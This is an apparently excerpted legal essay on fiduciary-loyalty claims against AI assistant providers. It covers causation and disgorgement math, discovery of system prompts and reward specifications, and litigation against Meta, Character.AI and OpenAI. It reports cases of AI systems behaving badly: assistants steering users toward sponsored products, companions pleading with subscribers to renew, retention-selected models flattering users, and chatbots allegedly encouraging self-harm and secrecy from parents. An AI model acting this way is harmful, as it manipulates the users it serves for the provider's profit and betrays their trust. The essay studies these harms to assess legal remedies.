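The court has to decide whether the assistant's conduct amounted to an undertaking, how much of its work the duty covered, and which facts were material. It then has to calculate the profit. English courts already do all of this for solicitors and company directors, so identifying the material facts and calculating the profit are fairly familiar tasks, but deciding whether an AI assistant's conduct amounted to an undertaking is new.

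Shifting the burden of proof helps the user much less when her complaint is about engagement or dependence. She can point to a commission as a conflict of interest. But every company that sells subscriptions wants renewals, so showing that the company profits when she stays proves very little. She has to show that the goal of retaining users influenced a decision about the assistant. The company holds that evidence, so she may need its documents before the burden shifts at all.

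### Linking a commission to one answer

A user who wants compensation for her own loss, and not just the company's profit, ordinarily has to show that the breach caused it. This is difficult even with excellent statistics. In the paired test of the dishwasher agent, it recommended brand A in 58% of runs when A was the sponsor and in 41% when it wasn't. Among a million users, 580,000 would receive that recommendation, and 410,000 would have received it anyway. If the sponsorship never put anyone off brand A, the chance that it changed the answer for a particular user who was told to buy A is

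(0.58 − 0.41)/0.58 ≈ 0.29

Civil courts generally require proof that a claim is more likely true than not. Each of the 580,000 users has only a 29% chance of having been redirected, so all of their claims would fail, although the company certainly redirected 170,000 of them. The probability exceeds 50% only when sponsorship more than doubles the rate at which users choose the sponsored product. The persuasive bookshop chatbot had an effect this large. Readers chose sponsored books 61.2% of the time with persuasion and 26.8% without it, so a reader who chose one with persuasion had a 56% chance of having been redirected. Some American courts apply the same reasoning to drugs and chemicals that raise the risk of a disease. A company that steers users moderately would therefore be less likely to owe damages than one that steers them heavily, even if it steers far more people in total.

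Disgorgement avoids the question of which users the company redirected. If brand A paid $20 for each recommendation, the company received $11.6 million. It would probably argue that it should give up only the $3.4 million from the 170,000 redirected users. *Murad* suggests that the company would owe the full $11.6 million, less any allowance for its work.

Profit from engagement is harder to calculate, because most of a subscription pays for a service the user wanted. The figure may be available from the company's own A/B test. Suppose 62% of subscribers renewed with a companion that pleads with them to stay, and 60% with one that doesn't. Among a million subscribers paying $20 a month, the pleading version would bring in 20,000 extra renewals, worth $400,000 a month.

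### Claims too small to bring

Genasci Smith and colleagues conclude that private lawsuits would not be enough to hold companies to account, even if Congress gave users a right to sue. They give two reasons. Most users will never learn that they have a claim, because a breach such as steering a user to an affiliate is designed to be invisible to them. Such a breach also typically costs the user little, and a user has little reason to sue over $20 when the filing fee in an American federal court is $405.

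Disgorgement makes it easier for users to combine their claims because it depends on what the company did, not on each user's loss. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the UK Supreme Court stopped a claim on behalf of about four million iPhone users whom Google had allegedly tracked, because the law required proof of each person's damage. In 2024 the Court of Appeal allowed a representative claim against the patent attorneys Marks & Clerk, who allegedly took secret commissions for referring clients to a company that renews patents. The firm's own accounts show the sums, so a court can deal with many clients at once.

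American users face other obstacles. Many companies' terms of use require private arbitration and forbid group claims, and the US Supreme Court generally enforces such terms. Federal courts also hear only people with a concrete injury, so they may reject claims for a remedy that requires no loss. California law entitles people to a company's unjustly earned profits even when they have lost nothing. For that reason, the federal appeals court for California accepted in a 2020 case about Facebook's tracking of its users that such profits could be injury enough, though other courts may disagree.

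Some statutes fix a sum for each violation, so nobody has to measure the loss. In *Doe v. Perplexity*, a user alleges that the AI search company Perplexity passed his chats about his finances to Google and Meta for advertising, and that it does this even in "Incognito" mode. One of the California privacy laws he relies on provides $5,000 per violation. *As Companies Monetize AI, Courts Will Weigh In* (Batt, 2026) notes that he also claims deceit, negligence and unjust enrichment, and that a company could defeat all his claims by getting users' informed consent first. Fiduciary law allows the same defence, and the alleged wrong, using a client's confidences for profit, is a typical breach of loyalty.

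### Intent without a mind

A fiduciary's intentions matter less than intentions do in many other areas of law. The trustee in *Keech* had to hand over the lease although the court found no fraud. The US Supreme Court applied a similar idea in *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963) to a firm that mailed investment advice to about 5,000 subscribers. On six occasions the firm bought shares shortly before recommending them, then sold at a profit once the price had risen. The advice may have been good, but the firm didn't tell its subscribers about these trades. The court held that the regulator could get a court order making the firm disclose such dealings without proving that it meant to hurt its clients or that they had lost money.

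Other laws do depend on the defendant's intent, and a company might reply that its software intended nothing. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, try to answer this defense by comparing AI programs to agents who act for other people and create risks but have no intentions of their own. They argue that the people and companies that use such agents should bear the responsibility.

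Two methods have been proposed for dealing with intention, both familiar from existing law. A court can presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Or it can ignore intention and judge the company by an objective standard, such as how a reasonable company would have designed, trained and supervised the program. Courts already interpret contracts by what a reasonable person would think the parties meant, whatever they privately had in mind.

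The usual argument for asking about a person's actual state of mind is that it protects freedom, since someone who fears punishment for an innocent mistake may keep quiet when she ought to speak. Ayres and Balkin answer that a program has no liberty to protect and doesn't censor itself out of fear. That is true, but a developer worried about lawsuits may make its assistant less frank with everyone.

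Their approach is most useful when nobody chose the result, as when a company selects model versions by user retention and ends up with one that flatters users. After April 2025, a developer can hardly say that such a result was unforeseeable. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* makes a related argument about negligence, that developers should not escape liability because the exact path from their system to the harm was new or obscure.

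Ayres and Balkin also argue that a company that uses AI to perform fiduciary functions should owe its clients the "highest care", and that nobody should get a lighter duty by replacing a human agent with software. An investment adviser that swaps its staff for a chatbot would therefore remain a fiduciary. This principle doesn't help the user of a shopping assistant, whose provider may never have been a fiduciary.

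"Highest care" is also an imperfect description of loyalty. A company could train and test its assistant with great care and still take a commission on what the assistant recommends. For copyright, Ayres and Balkin suggest a defence for companies that take reasonable steps to reduce infringement. A similar defence would weaken the duty of loyalty, because a breach of that duty depends on whether the client consented, not on how hard the company tried.

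Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, would go further and let courts treat some AI conduct as intentional. A court would weigh factors for each legal purpose, without treating the system as a legal person. They apply this approach to claims that a chatbot caused a user's death. Proving disloyalty rarely requires it, because the competing interest belongs to a company, and companies make their decisions through people.

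### Records of what shaped the assistant

Six kinds of company record would help most to prove disloyalty:

- Commission contracts prove the conflict and give its dates and rates.
- The system prompt, with its earlier versions, reveals whether the operator named a sponsor and for how long.
- The reward specification (the scoring rules used in training and the instructions given to human raters) reveals whether a reply earned points for holding the user's attention.
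- A/B results establish what the company knew about a version before releasing it, and how much it stood to gain.
- Minutes, messages and approvals from a launch record which figure won when two of them pointed in different directions.
- Chat logs preserve what the user saw and, if there are enough of them, whether other users saw the same.

Much of what the public knows about such decisions comes from journalists. OpenAI employees described the April 2025 launch to *The New York Times*. Reuters obtained Meta's internal chatbot rules, which permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. According to The Nation's *A Landmark Suit Against Meta and YouTube Opens the Floodgate*, Meta's legal, policy and engineering leaders and its chief ethicist had approved these rules. Meta removed the passage after Reuters asked about it.

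A claimant can get such documents through discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit at which each side must hand over relevant material and let the other question its witnesses under oath. But if a complaint alleges too few facts, a judge will usually dismiss it before the case gets that far. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements. It makes every other allegation "upon information and belief", which means the claimant has reason to think it true but can't yet prove it.

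Claimants may also not know that a relevant record exists. In a *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI, a woman whose stalker allegedly used ChatGPT refers to an internal "Mass Casualty Weapons" classifier, a program that flags conversations on that subject. She says the company has never mentioned it in its public policies or safety documents. If she is right, other claimants would not have known to request the classifier's results.

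Regulators can demand documents before anyone sues. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they make money from engagement with companion chatbots and how they test for harm. The companies included OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI. The FTC can publish general findings from such an inquiry, but it must keep trade secrets confidential, so users may never see the answers that would help them prove a breach.

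Neither route works if the company has not kept records. System prompts change within minutes, and companies retire old models. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but most shopping assistants and AI companions fall outside that category, which covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring. A useful log for a shopping assistant would include the model version, the system prompt, the products that the search tool returned, any payments attached to them and the notice the user saw. A court could then recreate the conditions that produced an answer and rerun the assistant under them.

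Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that when an agent acts on another website, it logs in with its user's credentials, so the website's records show only the user. If something goes wrong, no record ties the action to the company responsible. They propose a standard credential that names the user, the company behind the agent and the limits of the agent's authority. They also propose incident reports, which would go to the FTC.

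Companies will say that reward specifications and system prompts are trade secrets. Courts seldom accept this as a reason to withhold relevant evidence altogether. They usually let the other side's lawyers and experts read it under an order that forbids them to share it. This access is enough to decide a case, but other users learn nothing from it, and a settlement can keep the documents private permanently.

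Privacy is a harder problem, because proving a pattern requires other people's chats. In November 2025, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats, with identifying details removed, in the copyright cases brought by *The New York Times* and others. OpenAI objected that almost all of the chats had nothing to do with the dispute. Removing those details may not be enough to protect people who tell a chatbot about their illnesses and marriages. A court hearing a loyalty claim could instead have an independent expert search the logs on the company's own computers and report only totals.

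### How other legal standards compare

Other laws cover some of the same conduct without requiring a fiduciary relationship. In the table, "Article 5" refers to the AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques, and the last row describes the EU's new Product Liability Directive.

| Standard | Conflict of interest | Deception | Intent | Harm | Causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiduciary loyalty | Yes, or an unauthorised profit, plus a fiduciary relationship | No | No | Not for disgorgement | The profit must come from the breach or the position; the user's choice need not have changed |
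| FTC deception | No | Yes, a misleading claim or omission about something that matters to consumers | No | No actual loss | Likely to affect a choice |
| FTC unfairness | No | No | No | Substantial injury, actual or likely, that consumers can't reasonably avoid and benefits don't outweigh | The practice causes the injury or is likely to |
| Article 5 | No | A deceptive, manipulative or subliminal technique | Harmful effect can suffice, but the technique must be "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive, or subliminal | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | The person makes a decision they would not otherwise have made |
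| Product liability | No; a defect | No | No | Injury, or damage to property or data | The defect caused the damage; courts can presume this |

Deception is the easiest of these to prove from outside a company, because the claim is public and outsiders can compare it with the chats. If a provider advertises impartial advice and sells its recommendations, the FTC does not have to show that anyone lost money. The agency's endorsement guidelines also call for disclosing connections that might affect how much weight people give a recommendation. According to Genasci Smith and colleagues, however, the FTC's cases against AI companies have mostly concerned exaggerated claims. One target was DoNotPay, which had advertised an AI lawyer. A deception case is harder to bring against a provider that promises nothing.

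An unfairness claim fits better when the provider has kept quiet, and the FTC accepts that a small loss to many people can be a substantial injury. Genasci Smith and colleagues see the FTC's recent actions against manipulative website designs as a possible precedent. But the agency lacks the most suitable remedy, which is recovering the company's gains. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the law the FTC usually used to seek injunctions in court did not also let it recover those gains. The FTC can still seek money for consumers by a slower and narrower route.

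Article 5 of the AI Act seems closest to the subject because it prohibits techniques that distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It also prohibits exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, which are not binding, the word "purposefully" covers a system that learned to manipulate in training without anyone intending it. The requirement of significant harm excludes many more cases. A user who overpays by $25 has probably not suffered significant harm, while one whom a chatbot talks into a ruinous loan might have. National authorities enforce the ban with fines, but the article does not entitle the user to compensation.

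The new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive gives her considerable help:

- Once she has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and can require it in a form that is easy to understand.
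- If the company fails to disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective.
- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it, and the company can try to rebut the presumption.

Disclosure has to be proportionate, and courts must protect trade secrets. These rules would suit a loyalty claim, but the directive doesn't cover purely financial loss. It compensates for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to private property or data. A person whose companion app caused diagnosed depression could use it, but not someone whose assistant sold her overpriced insurance. Under American product liability law, too, the buyer of a defective product usually can't recover a purely financial loss in tort.

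The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but abandoned it in 2025. The directive would have provided for disclosure of evidence and presumptions in fault-based claims, which in some countries can cover financial loss. A European user who has lost only money therefore has to rely mainly on consumer law and contract, or on any duty of loyalty her national law recognises.

### Verdicts and settlements

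The most important finding so far concerns social media. In March 2026 a California jury awarded a young woman, who appeared in court as Kaley, $6 million in damages from Meta and YouTube. She had started using Instagram at nine. Her lawyers blamed features such as autoplaying videos and endless scrolling for her compulsive use, anxiety and suicidal thoughts. According to The Nation, they borrowed from the lawsuits against tobacco companies, which proved that those companies knew of the harm, designed their products to be addictive anyway and hid what they knew.

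The verdict shows that a jury can treat design for attention as the cause of a personal injury. It doesn't bind other courts, and an appeal was still possible when The Nation reported it. The verdict also depended on serious harm, so it would not help a user who had only spent more time with an assistant than she needed to.

Meta also lost a $375 million judgment in New Mexico. Batt explains that the state won by showing that Meta had publicly misrepresented how safe its platforms were for children, not that the platforms had endangered children. A state can therefore win a case based on a company's public statements without proving how its algorithms work.

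No comparable finding exists for a chatbot. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after forming an attachment to a character on Character.AI. His mother sued the company and Google, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him. In a preliminary ruling in 2025, the judge let most of her claims proceed and rejected the argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). The companies settled in January 2026 on undisclosed terms and without admitting liability, so no court decided whether the design had caused his death.

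### Kentucky's case against Character.AI

Kentucky sued Character Technologies and its two founders on January 8, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) calls it the first chatbot harm case by a state. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the company designed its characters to entice children and put engagement ahead of their wellbeing, and that the chatbots encourage isolation and psychological manipulation.

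The state has to prove what the founders knew, and much of its early evidence is public. It quotes one founder, Noam Shazeer, describing the fun of building the product as "throw something out there and let people use it however they want". It also cites a 2022 research paper in which, it says, both founders endorsed safety objectives that the product did not meet at launch. Such remarks are fair evidence of haste but weak evidence that anyone chose a particular feature to exploit users.

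The state first filed the complaint with many specific allegations blacked out. In October 2026 it filed an unredacted version, which Reuters described in a report carried by The Indian Express. The unredacted complaint quotes chats in which characters allegedly insulted users and encouraged self-harm. It also cites a March 2025 email in which a user reported an abusive reply to the company's help centre. If genuine, the email matters more than most of the chats, because it suggests someone had warned the company. The circumstances of the chats are unclear, so a reader can't tell how often ordinary users saw such replies.

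Kilpatrick's *Kentucky Enforcement Action Against Character .AI* lists five claims: unfair and deceptive practices, exploitation of children's data, violation of the state's new data protection act, violation of other privacy protections, and unjust enrichment. None is for breach of fiduciary duty, but the state does want the company to give up its gains, according to The State AG Report's *Kentucky AG Moves To Shut Down Unsafe AI Chats*. It also wants an injunction and civil penalties, which WKMS's *Kentucky AG’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026) puts at $2,000 per count.

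Character.AI said in response to the original suit that users' safety was its highest priority, and that it had gone further than the law required by removing open-ended chats for Americans under 18. The case is pending, and no court has ruled that the allegations are true.

### The suits against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1, 2026, for creating a public nuisance and violating the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. It alleges that they marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing it was dangerous, and that the memory feature, switched on by default, led users to engage more. The state wants to hold Altman personally liable, arguing that he chose which features went into production.

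Much of Florida's evidence consists of advertisements, including posts that present ChatGPT as a way to manage one's healthcare, and Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". Florida uses these to show deception, but a fiduciary claimant could also use them to argue that OpenAI had undertaken to act as an adviser. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects other plaintiffs to use the suit as a playbook whether Florida wins or loses.

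Eight more states sued OpenAI separately on October 14, 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* (2026) reports that all eight allege the company presented ChatGPT as safer than it was and failed to protect vulnerable users. Arizona also alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to simulate compassion and prolong engagement, and that it sometimes discouraged minors from telling their parents what they had shared. The cases have only begun, and OpenAI points to its safeguards and says it continues to strengthen them.

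Families and users have brought their own suits against OpenAI. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued in August 2025, alleging that OpenAI's systems detected how serious his conversations had become but that the company put engagement and session length ahead of his safety (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI expressed its sympathy and said it was reviewing the filing. Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint* (2025), filed for the user Allan Brooks, alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be "addictive, deceptive and sycophantic". Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) makes similar allegations about GPT-4o after the death of Alice Carrier, including that the model's imitation of empathy led her to place "unwarranted trust" in it.

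Plaintiffs can have trouble getting even the chat transcripts. The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself in 2025, sued that December, alleging a design defect in ChatGPT. At the time, lawyers were still seeking transcripts from the days before the deaths, according to Legal Newsline's *Murderer’s estate blames talks with ChatGPT for his crime*.

Some suits concern commercial losses rather than deaths. Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* describes a woman who says that confidentiality agreements from ChatGPT left her intellectual property exposed. She is suing for failure to warn, misrepresentation, breach of contract and violations of consumer law. She relied on ChatGPT for something close to legal advice, but she complains that the advice was bad, not that it served a rival interest.

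None of the claims reported in these cases is for breach of fiduciary duty. Most of the claimants allege serious harm, for which negligence, product liability and consumer law already offer a remedy, whereas a fiduciary claim would first require them to establish a new duty. They still allege many of the facts that would support such a duty, including that the company invited their trust and that the product's design served the company's growth. A user who lost little or nothing to a hidden commission would have more reason to claim a breach of loyalty, since the other areas of law offer her less, but she is also much less likely to find out that she has a case.
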